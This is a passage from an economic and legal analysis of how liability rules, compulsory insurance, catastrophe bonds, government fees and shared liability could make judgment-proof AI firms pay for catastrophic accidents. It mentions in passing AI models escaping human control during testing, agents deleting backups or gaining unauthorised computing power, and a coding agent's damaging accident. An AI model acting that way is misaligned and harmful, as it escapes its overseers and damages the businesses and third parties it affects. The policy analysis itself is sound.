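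The automatic cut-off from earlier is such a precaution. In Kim and Koh's model, a firm takes proper care only if its assets are at least

h + x/p

where h is the harm that remains with proper care, x is the cost of that care and p is the probability of an accident. For the cut-off, this gives the same $250 million as before: the remaining $200 million of harm, plus the $1 million yearly cost divided by the 2% chance of an accident. A regulator who saw that a well-run system could do $200 million of damage, and set the capital requirement at $200 million, would set it too low. Firms that just met it would skip the cut-off and cause accidents ten times as large.

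In Shavell's model, firms with almost enough assets to cover the harm they might cause take almost enough care, but in Kim and Koh's model, firms take no care until their assets reach a threshold. If accidents at firms that take no care do enough harm, the best policy is to ban every firm below that threshold.

Kim and Koh also conclude that letting firms meet the requirement with insurance is better than insisting on capital, and that the required amount should then be at least as high. But they assume that the policy pays a fixed sum after an accident and that the firm keeps whatever it doesn't owe to victims, so the firm profits from keeping the accident small. Real liability insurance pays only the damages, so most of the benefit of the cut-off would go to the insurer.

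The deployer would therefore install the cut-off only if the insurer checked for it and charged less. If the law required $300 million in combined assets and insurance cover, the cut-off would reduce a fair premium from about $5.8 million to $4 million, saving well over the $1 million it costs. An insurer could probably verify a cut-off, or a backup that an agent can't delete, much more easily than it could judge whether a developer had trained its model carefully.

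### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on how these rules affect an industry comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that it doesn't leak. A small company could collect the income from a well and go bankrupt before plugging it, leaving the state to pay for plugging the "orphan" well.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond or similar security. A bond is a promise by another company, often an insurer, to pay if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. That company can normally recover the money from the producer, so it has good reason to look closely at the producer before issuing the bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that premiums reflected both a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. The required bonds were modest,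 from $25,000 for a producer with ten wells or fewer to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had already assigned each producer a renewal month. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of producers that had just become subject to the rule with that of similar producers not yet subject to it.

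Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share hardly changed, at 7.1% and 7.0%. Output from the smallest four-fifths of producers fell by about 5% on average. Nearly all of these producers had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

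After the rule, companies leaving the industry orphaned about three wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and the improvement came from small producers. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The figures for blowouts are less certain than those for exits. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, and dates the fall in blowouts from June 2001, nine months before any producer had to comply. Some producers may have prepared early, but something else may also have made drilling safer. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a fall of 51%, which is still large. The other rules Texas changed at the time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the fall.

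The bonds have not solved the problem of unplugged wells because they are far too small. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the $37.9 billion that plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost.

Companies can still pass the remaining liability to weaker firms. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied sales of American oil and gas wells and found that wells earning little money were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produced similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged. If the insurance requirement is low, AI firms could similarly leave the riskiest work to firms that barely meet it.

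Texas's bonds probably worked as well as they did because the companies issuing them had to decide which producers to guarantee. Unplugged wells are common, so these companies can learn a lot about a producer's risk from its record. But the absence of past catastrophes doesn't show whether an AI deployer has been careful or lucky, so an insurer would have to inspect its safeguards instead.

### Leaking fuel tanks

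Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into drinking water. American law requires the owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup, and many states set up public funds to help them meet that requirement. These funds generally did not charge owners more for tanks that were more likely to leak.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied what happened when Michigan ended its fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance instead. Leaks became more than 20% less frequent, with over 3,000 fewer in eight years. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them.

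This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe care, because a tank's age and construction are easy to check. The owners needed insurance both before and after the change, so the study shows the benefit of basing premiums on risk rather than of requiring insurance. An AI insurer that charged every deployer the same premium would lose that benefit, even if insurance were compulsory.

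Insurance has not always improved safety. Chen and colleagues (2022) report evidence of moral hazard among firms that bought environmental liability insurance in China. Whether insurance would work for AI as it did for Michigan's fuel tanks depends mostly on whether insurers can tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

### Which AI firms should have to insure?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. A contract chain can therefore defeat a requirement that applies to the wrong firm.

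Suppose developers must insure but deployers need not. If only the deployer is liable for the $2 billion accident, and the contract caps what it can recover from the developer at $2 million, the developer owes $2 million and its insurer pays no more than that, even if the policy limit is $20 billion. The insurance requirement neither helps the victims nor makes either firm more careful.

If deployers must insure but developers need not, the deployer's insurer pays the victims. The deployer also has a reason to take care if the insurer can check whether it does. But the requirement doesn't help if a model escapes while its developer is testing it, because no deployer is involved.

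| Accident | What victims gain if only developers must insure | What victims gain if only deployers must insure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer is liable, and a $2 million cap applies | Nothing | Up to $1.983 billion |
| The developer is also liable and can pay in full | Nothing | Nothing |
| The developer is also liable but cannot pay in full | Up to the developer's policy limit | Up to the deployer's policy limit |
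| A small developer's model escapes during tests | Up to the developer's policy limit | Nothing |

Requiring deployers to carry insurance can also make the developer more careful, because deployers would pay extra for a safer model that lowered their premiums, much as a wealthy deployer would. The insurer would have to know which models were safer, which a small deployer usually can't judge for itself.

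Insurance is much more affordable when many deployers share the risk. In the earlier case of 100 deployers that each cause $20 million of harm, full cover would cost each deployer about $360,000 a year, assuming its insurer could recover $2 million from the developer. A model with half the risk would save the 100 deployers $18 million a year. If the developer could capture a quarter of that saving, and also expected to pay $2 million a year less in capped claims, it would gain $6.5 million by spending $6 million on care. Without compulsory insurance, it would gain only $5.75 million and wouldn't buy the care.

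The difficulty moves to the insurer, which would need $2 billion for 100 simultaneous claims, although each policy looks small and ordinary.

Requiring this of every business that uses AI would be wasteful. A restaurant that uses a chatbot to take bookings, for example, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance only for certain AI applications. (Three of the seven authors work for companies in the Japanese insurance group Aioi, which could benefit.) A regulator could start with systems that control infrastructure or can change software that many other companies use.

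The same report notes that people who deliberately misuse AI may be judgment-proof too. A terrorist group that used a model to build a weapon would not buy insurance, and insurers do not cover deliberate attacks. The developer is the firm that could insure against that danger, but its policy would help victims only if a court held the developer liable for failing to prevent the misuse.

The required amount should depend on how much damage a system could do, not on the size of the firm. A small start-up with access to the controls of a power grid could do more damage than a supermarket chain that uses AI to write advertisements. The $5 million that California requires for self-driving cars could pay for a serious crash, but not for a software fault that made hundreds of cars crash on the same day.

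### Could insurers price the risk?

Trout expects that insurers asked to cover catastrophic AI risk would refuse, exclude much of it, or charge more than 10% of the policy limit a year. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At 10%, insuring against the $2 billion accident would cost $200 million a year, ten times the fair price for a careful deployer. Premiums that high would force many worthwhile services to close.

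Insurers can't rely on past losses when a technology is new and disasters are rare, so they have to model what could cause an accident, as they do for earthquakes and nuclear plants. Trout reviewed how insurers have coped with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that they price a danger fairly well once they know about it, even if they are unsure how likely it is. Insurers did badly with losses they had not imagined, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during COVID-19.

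By that standard, insurers might be able to price the risk that a coding agent shuts down thousands of companies, because smaller accidents of that kind have already happened. They would find it harder to price the risk that a model escapes human control.

Trout compares two ways to write an insurance requirement. The worse one applies to many developers and deployers, requires coverage limits of around $100 million and lets insurers add many exclusions. Insurers would compete for customers in a new market and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The largest AI firms would satisfy the rule with a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. If a captive insures only its parent, no outsider checks the firm's precautions and no outside money is available to victims.

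The better version of compulsory insurance applies to a few leading developers and covers only the catastrophic risks that policies normally exclude. It bans captive insurers that cover only their parent company and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.

Trout prefers mutuals because their owners are also the people they insure. If one member is reckless, the others pay, so they have reason to watch each other. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. But American Nuclear Insurers shows that a specialised insurer with outside shareholders can also make an industry safer. It covers only nuclear risks, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

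A single insurer would also keep the benefit of its own safety research. If one of several competing insurers pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price without having paid for the work.

But under negligence, courts often judge a firm against normal practice in its industry, so a monopoly insurer can reduce the claims it pays by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore thinks the requirement would work better with strict liability, which American law does not generally impose on developers.

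A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have very few members. If five members shared a $20 billion loss equally, the developer that caused it would bear only $4 billion. That developer would have less incentive to prevent the accident than if it were uninsured and could pay the full amount, unless its premium fell when it took more care. To set such premiums, the mutual would need to see each member's unreleased models and safety tests, which developers would be reluctant to show to a body their rivals own.

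Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from either kind of requirement. But its simplest interest would be in a rule that makes as many AI firms as possible buy ordinary policies, and the argument goes against such a rule.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw on the history of cyber insurance, which many people once expected to improve companies' security.

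One obstacle is that insurers struggle to learn from accidents. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods describe how lawyers often take charge after a data breach. To stop opponents from using the investigators' findings in court, the lawyers may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong and limit who can see any report. The insurer may then pay for the breach without learning which precaution would have prevented it.

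An AI developer facing a $2 billion claim would have at least as much reason to hide such findings. Strict liability would help somewhat, because the developer could no longer escape liability by concealing its carelessness. A requirement to report accidents to the insurer or a regulator could help more, though it would need to protect the firm's legitimate secrets.

Competition is another obstacle, because cyber insurers that want to grow have reason to accept customers with weak security rather than lose them to a rival. Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so insurers still have little reason to try to prevent the worst accidents.

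Trout views the largest cyber policies more favourably. A few major insurers sell these policies and have invested in modelling and loss prevention for them. The two views are partly compatible, because Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts apply most strongly to a rule that makes thousands of deployers buy small policies from competing insurers. A single insurer covering a few developers would avoid much of the competitive pressure, but nobody knows whether it could measure the risk that an advanced model poses.

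Trout's version also leaves the contract chain in place. It covers developers' liability for catastrophic harm, but many of the financially weak deployers that could end up with the loss would remain uninsured. To close that gap, lawmakers would have to require deployers to carry insurance too, or make developers liable for what deployers can't pay.

### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers don't have enough money, investors might provide it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Catastrophe bonds are quite different from the bonds in Texas.

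A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds, which would keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return. Investors would get their money back when the bond ended unless a catastrophe had happened, in which case some or all of it would go towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims wouldn't have to depend on the developer or an insurer being able to pay after the accident.

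The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a return of 10–14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. This would cover at most a quarter of the damage from the accident in the example. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but the leading developers could already pay that much themselves.

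To reward care, each developer's payments would depend partly on an independent safety rating. A developer that paid $10 million a year and halved its risk might save around $5 million if its payments were exactly proportional to its risk. That saving is slightly less than the $6 million that care costs in the example. A crude or easily manipulated rating could also reward paperwork instead of safety.

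The choice of trigger also matters, because victims could wait for years if the bond pays only after a court awards damages. The bond could instead pay as soon as something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, but no simple measurement will match the actual harm very well. Basing payment on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but it would do less to reward careful developers.

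A trigger that depends on the developer's liability also lets contracts between the firms limit what the bond pays. In the example, where only the deployer is liable and the cap applies, the court would order the developer to pay at most $2 million. The rest of the bond's money would stay with investors while the victims went unpaid. Bonds could help with this accident only if their terms allowed payment to victims regardless of the contracts between the firms.

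Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with a fall in the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would coincide with one, because investors would sell AI shares. Investors would therefore want a higher return on AI catastrophe bonds, although some might combine the bonds with bets against technology companies.

AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would signal a greater risk than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors can't judge the risk.

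### The government as insurer

Governments often take on risk when private insurers withdraw. American insurers would not cover early nuclear plants, and affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared after September 11. In both cases the government pushed insurers to offer some cover and took on part of the risk itself. A government may have little choice but to bear some of the losses after a disaster, since it can hardly promise that it won't help the victims or rescue an essential industry.

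A government that charges nothing for this protection, or charges everyone the same, gives firms no reason to be careful. The Michigan fuel tanks suggest that this can be costly. The United States charged nuclear operators for its early guarantees, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

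*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme to cover disasters too large for private insurance. Developers whose models exceeded a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for every training run, which would reflect the developer's risk.

The fee would change the decision in the earlier example, where a developer with $200 billion would not spend $300 million a year to halve a 0.1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A fair fee would be $1 billion a year without the precautions and $500 million with them, so the developer would spend $300 million to save $500 million.

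The fee gives the developer this incentive even if the government could never pay for the disaster, because the developer pays it before anything happens. That matters for disasters that threaten human survival, which would leave nobody able to pay and perhaps nobody to compensate. Contracts can't remove the incentive either, because the developer owes the fee whichever firm a court would later hold liable, and even if it caps what its customers can recover.

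All of this depends on the government knowing the risk. Trout would estimate it by surveying experts, including the developers. Each would estimate the chance of particular disasters and predict how the others would answer. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would then pay more for answers that turned out more common than the experts had predicted. Under certain assumptions, including that most of the others answer honestly, an expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

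Developers would be tempted to report a low risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, making sure most of the experts are independent, and punishing collusion heavily.

But honest experts can all be wrong. If they put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be only $100 million and the precautions would reduce it by $50 million, so the developer would not spend $300 million on them. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

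The revenue could support safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals benefit from it too. Trout would let developers choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many contributors.

Trout offers the programme as an alternative to an earlier proposal by Weil. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, Weil would let courts order punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still could. Trout objects that this could conflict with constitutional limits on punitive damages, and that courts would have to guess how close each accident came to something worse. A fee could be charged without waiting for a smaller accident, which might never happen before the catastrophe.

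A fee on training would still do little about careless deployers. The developer pays it before any customer connects the model to a hospital or a power grid, so it would give a deployer with $15 million no extra reason to install a cut-off. The government could charge a separate fee for dangerous deployments, but it would have to inspect thousands of firms whose systems may change every week.

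## Making developers or the whole industry pay the shortfall

A training fee would give a developer a reason to be careful, but somebody still has to pay when a deployer with $15 million causes $2 billion of harm. Under a rule called residual liability, lawmakers could make another firm pay whatever the deployer can't. In an AI chain, the obvious candidate is the developer.

The deployer in the example would hand over its $15 million, and the developer would owe the other $1.985 billion. The cap in their contract would not reduce what the developer owes the victims.

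### What the developer would charge

Hay and Spier (2005) make the standard economic case for this rule in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. They ask who should pay when, for example, a lawnmower flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. If customers can pay for the harm they do, they alone should be liable, because they will then be careful and pay extra for safer products. If they can't, then under the best form of strict liability the customer pays as much as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest.

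Let x be what the manufacturer spends on safety, z what the customer spends on care, p(x, z) the probability of an accident, L the harm and y the customer's assets. Competition pushes the price down to the manufacturer's own costs:

x + p(x, z)(L − y)

The customer also spends z and expects to lose p(x, z)y. Altogether, using the product costs the customer

x + z + p(x, z)L

which is its full cost to society. A manufacturer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can lower its price and win customers, so it has the right reason to invest in safety. Customers stop buying products that aren't worth their full cost. They still take too little care themselves, because they have only y to lose.

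In the example, the developer would expect to pay $39.7 million a year without the $6 million of care and $19.85 million with it. It would therefore buy the care and raise its fee by $25.85 million to cover both. The deployer would also expect to lose $0.15 million of its own, bringing its total to $26 million. A deployer with $5 billion would face the same total, so the weak firm could no longer undercut it.

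As with compulsory insurance, a deployer that earns $1 million a year from the system would have to shut it down, but one that earns $30 million could keep running it.

Residual liability also changes the result when a flawed model causes $20 million of harm through each of 100 deployers that have only $15 million each. The developer would bear the $500 million that the deployers couldn't pay, so halving the risk would save it $5 million a year. If it could also capture a quarter of what the deployers would pay for a safer model, it would gain $8.75 million in total, more than the $6 million cost of halving the risk. Under the capped contracts, it gained only $5.75 million, so it didn't make the model safer.

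All this assumes the manufacturer can pay. A developer with $300 million would expect to lose at most $6 million a year, so it would skip the care and raise its fee by only $6 million. It could undercut the $60 billion developer by nearly $20 million a year. Residual liability would then move the problem up the chain without solving it, unless developers also had to hold insurance or capital.

### Safe customers who pay for dangerous ones

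Residual liability can also drive away harmless customers. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the market and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If only customers are liable but they have no money, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the best outcome because even the harmful buyers value the product at slightly more than its full cost of $310, including the harm.

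If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, it has to add the average harm of $3 to the price of every sale. The safe buyers leave at $13. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous 1% still buy. The rule eliminates nearly all of the product's value without preventing any of the harm these buyers cause.

This happens because the manufacturer can't tell the buyers apart and the dangerous ones care least about price. If the dangerous buyers were the first to leave when the price rose, residual liability would do better than holding only buyers liable.

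A developer can often tell its customers apart by asking what a system will control, and it can charge a power company more than a restaurant that uses the system to take bookings. But pricing this way requires knowing each customer's risk, and a developer selling to thousands of small firms through a website might charge them all more instead.

Customers also differ in wealth. If a developer charged everyone for unpaid damages, a solvent customer would pay for liability twice, once in the fee and again after an accident. In Hay and Spier's model, sellers avoid this by offering solvent customers a separate product that is too safe and too expensive for anyone else to want. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is still worthwhile if enough customers are insolvent. A developer that could check its customers' accounts or insurance could avoid this problem by charging solvent customers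 less.

### Checking customers and turning them away

A manufacturer usually loses control of a product after selling it, but a developer that runs its models on its own servers keeps control of them. In that respect, the developer is more like an online marketplace or a social network.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects firms with users. Some firms are safe and others do more harm than they are worth. The platform can discourage the harmful firms by raising its price, or spend money on audits to find and block them. Platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful firms can pay for the harm they do, but if they can't, it gives the platform a reason to discourage or block them.

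Whether a platform can keep out harmful firms by raising its price or has to audit them depends on how much the firms can pay in damages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful firm gains $12 from each dealing with a user and has an 11% chance of doing $200 of damage, while a safe firm gains $10 and has a 1% chance. If neither firm can pay any damages, the harmful firm will pay the platform more than the safe one will, so a higher price would drive out the safe firm first and the platform has to audit. If each could pay $50 in damages, the harmful firm's expected gain would fall to $6.50 and the safe firm's to $9.50, and a price of $9 would keep out only the harmful one. In this example, price can keep out only the harmful firm once each firm can pay more than $20.

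AI deployers with few assets are like the firms that can pay nothing, so a developer would have to inspect them as well as charge them more. Even if the model cost nothing to run, the $2 million fee in the example would cover the expected shortfall only if the chance of an accident were below about 0.1% a year. The developer would keep the restaurants as customers, but it would demand backups, human approval or proof of insurance from riskier customers and refuse some altogether.

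A platform that is liable for the full shortfall might refuse too many firms, because it ignores what a harmful firm would have gained if it hadn't been blocked. Hua and Spier therefore find that the best level of liability can be below the full shortfall. Using the numbers above, if firms can pay nothing, the platform should owe about $182 of the $200. The reduction is small here, but an AI developer might ignore much larger benefits, such as those to the patients of a hospital it turned away.

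Platform liability is also unnecessary if users bear all the harm, understand it and can see how carefully the platform checks. Those conditions don't hold when third parties are harmed. Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the economic case for shielding platforms from liability partly for this reason, and partly because so many bad actors on platforms are judgment-proof.

### When the supplier is the weak firm

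Sometimes the deployer is rich and the developer isn't. A bank might use a model from a developer with $300 million. Boyd and Ingberman (1996) study this arrangement in *The "Polluter Pays Principle"*, where polluters sell something that other businesses need and the law makes those businesses pay what a bankrupt polluter can't.

Buyers in their model can see how much capital a supplier has but not how careful it is. A supplier with more to lose will take more care, so buyers who might have to cover its debts prefer a well-funded one and will pay more for its product. Suppliers respond by raising more capital and spending more on safety.

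How the customers split the shortfall greatly affects how much victims collect. Suppose the $300 million developer causes $2 billion of harm and has ten customers: the bank and nine firms with $15 million each. If each customer owes an equal share of the shortfall, that share is $170 million. The bank pays it, the others pay $15 million each, and victims collect $605 million in total. If the customers are jointly and severally liable, the bank also has to cover what the other nine can't pay. It pays $1.565 billion, and victims collect the full $2 billion.

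A bank that foresaw this would avoid any developer with poor customers. Rich and poor buyers would then use separate suppliers. Boyd and Ingberman show that the resulting loss of economies of scale can make joint and several liability worse than not extending liability at all. Proportional shares always do better than leaving liability with the polluter, provided suppliers can charge rich and poor buyers different prices.

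If economies of scale are large enough, however, the buyers stay together and joint and several liability works best. AI may fit that case, because training a model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. But Boyd and Ingberman's analysis assumes many competing suppliers, and they concede that this may not hold when economies of scale are large.

### How extra liability can reduce care

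Making a richer firm liable can also make the weak firm more careless. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows this for lenders to judgment-proof companies. A lender that might have to compensate victims charges more for its loan. The company can pay that charge only if it survives, so the higher charge makes survival worth less to its owner, who then has less reason to prevent an accident.

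An AI developer that charged a deployer for its liability could also lead the deployer to take fewer precautions. Suppose the deployer will have $45 million at the end of the year if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is an accident. A precaution that costs $300,000 and lowers the risk of an accident by one percentage point is worth $450,000 to the deployer, so it takes the precaution. If the developer then adds $25 million to its fee, the deployer has only $20 million to lose. The precaution is now worth $200,000, which is less than it costs, so the deployer skips it.

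Pitchford finds that partial lender liability works best, and that requiring the owner to put in a minimum amount of equity is equivalent. In a reply to two comments, Pitchford (2001) accepts that the harmful effect is weaker when creditors have deep pockets and bargaining power, but gives cases where it remains.

The effect depends on the lender being unable to see the precaution. A developer that could check for the precaution would give a discount to deployers that took it, so they would take it. The law therefore shouldn't punish a developer for checking. In 1990, an American appeals court came close to doing that to banks when it suggested that a lender could be liable for toxic waste if it was involved enough to influence how a borrower handled the waste. Lenders had reason to avoid such involvement until Congress protected them in 1996. A developer would gain nothing by avoiding checks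 if it owed the shortfall whether or not it supervised the deployer.

### One payer for a nuclear accident

Lawmakers can also decide in advance which firm pays, no matter who was at fault. This is called channelling, and nuclear power is the best-known example. Most countries with nuclear plants make the operator solely liable. The United States gets nearly the same result through insurance. Victims there can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance pays on the supplier's behalf.

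The American system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Operators must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. They pay this levy only after an accident.

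| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Levy after the accident | Operators of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if needed | The same operators | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress acts | – |

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal court must approve a plan for which claims to pay first before victims receive more than 15% of the fund. The total ceiling is about $16.3 billion, and the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster is many times that. Victims depend on politicians for any compensation above the ceiling.

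The system guarantees a large sum but gives the operator at fault little financial reason to be careful. In a $10 billion accident, the operator's insurer would pay $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million whether or not it caused the accident.

Nuclear operators have other reasons to avoid accidents, including the value of the plant and the risk that regulators will close it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how they also monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs. Because the industry is closely regulated, its operators' behaviour can't show what a shared levy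 would achieve alone.

### Copying nuclear law for AI

Trout, who wrote the 2024 paper as an independent researcher, proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced models. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat, or whether critical infrastructure was involved.

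The developer would be the only firm liable. It would be strictly liable, up to a ceiling, and would have to carry insurance. In the example, it would owe the full $2 billion whatever the terms of its contract.

One of Trout's arguments for compulsory insurance is that the developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a risk they don't believe in. The ceiling keeps that premium affordable. Trout thinks raising the ceiling far above $200 billion would probably stop some AI development without making the rest any safer. But Trout later estimated that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, so the developer or the government would have to back most of a $200 billion ceiling.

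The greatest drawback of exclusive liability is that it frees rich deployers from liability. A bank that carelessly gave an agent access to its payment systems would owe the victims nothing. Under residual liability, the bank would pay as much as it could and the developer would pay only the rest. Trout answers that deployers have less influence over accidents as models become more autonomous. That may prove true, but in the PocketOS accident, an overly powerful access token and badly placed backups mattered as much as the model's mistake. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting the developer recover money from a reckless deployer.

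A start-up might also be unable to afford the insurance. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry but replies that the industry tends towards monopoly anyway. A developer that gives its model away has no fee it could raise to cover its liability, and it can't cut off a dangerous user. Full liability for every downloaded copy would probably stop any firm with assets to lose from releasing open models, even ones that are mostly useful and harmless. Exempting open models would avoid this but give risky deployers a reason to switch to them.

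Even under strict liability, harm would be hard to trace to a downloaded model, especially if someone has retrained it or combined it with other models.

### Rivals who pay for each other

A $200 billion disaster would bankrupt the $60 billion developer as well as the deployer. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other leading developers pay the remaining $140 billion. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

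Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its AI revenue, the size of its models and the computing power behind them. A developer with 30% of the risk would owe $42 billion. Friedman expects firms facing such bills to watch each other, share safety tools and set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

Developers may not watch each other closely. Suppose one developer has a 0.1% chance each year of leaving a $100 billion shortfall, and a $40 million fix would remove that risk. If four rivals split the shortfall equally, the fix would save them $100 million a year on average, but each would save only $25 million, so none would pay for it alone. Each would prefer the others to pay, a problem economists call free-riding.

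Developers could agree to split the cost, but then rivals would be meeting to discuss each other's unreleased models. They could use the same meetings to fix prices, delay products or write safety standards that newcomers can't satisfy. Friedman thinks honest safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A broad exemption would make collusion easier, so the exemption would need to cover only safety information and require a regulator to attend the meetings.

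The formula also does little to reward care, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A developer that doubled its safety spending and kept growing would owe a larger share than before.

A developer could become more reckless if it knows that rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to have rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or deliver a dangerous model to a less scrupulous buyer. The rivals might therefore pay earlier, as a loan. That would protect the safety work but weaken the threat of bankruptcy.

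An AI catastrophe would also scare investors away from every AI company at once, so the rivals would owe the money just when it was hardest to raise.

Friedman's plan has a more basic gap for contract chains, because it starts only when a developer can't pay what it owes, and a developer protected by the cap can easily pay its $2 million. Friedman acknowledges that the plan depends on the underlying liability law. To close the gap, the plan would have to be combined with a rule that makes the developer liable for its customer's shortfall.

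### Charging for a disaster that hasn't happened

The largest disasters could bankrupt the whole industry or leave no working courts. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, so that developers would pay before such a disaster happens.

Suppose a weakness in a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The same weakness has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. To make the developer face the missing $1 billion, a court would add $50 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. A developer with $200 billion could pay that. If it could halve both risks with $300 million of precautions, it would buy them, because they would save it $500 million a year in expected punitive damages.

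The method works only if warning accidents are much more common than the disaster. If the warning accident had only a 0.2% chance of happening, the award would have to be $500 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

A developer might also avoid nearly all its punitive damages by spending $20 million on a patch that prevented the $100 million accidents, which serve as warnings, but left the larger risk unchanged. Weil would therefore tie the award to how far precautions against the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. That is sensible in principle, but it adds to the guesswork that Trout objects to. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01%, the right award would be $5 billion, and a court that awarded $50 billion would deter a great deal of useful work.

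American law is a long way from allowing this. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness, and they have no precedent for basing these awards on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Legislatures would still face the constitutional limits Trout points to. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and a $50 billion award would be 500 times the $100 million of harm. An award of nine times the harm would be $900 million, and halving the risk of having to pay it would save the developer only $9 million a year.

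Chen's economic model supports part of the idea. When courts can't make firms pay in full for extreme losses, charging them more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can leave society better off, partly because firms then give their products less autonomy. But the model implies that liability can't produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and that direct regulation can do better at this.

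Punitive damages are harder to shift by contract than ordinary damages. In the Deepwater Horizon case, for example, the court would not make BP cover its contractors' punitive damages. But punitive damages achieve nothing if only a deployer with $15 million is liable.

### Why voiding the cap isn't enough

A simpler reform would bar developers from capping their liability to deployers. It would cost little to administer, and if a faulty model caused an accident, it could let victims collect in full through the insolvent deployer's claim against the developer.

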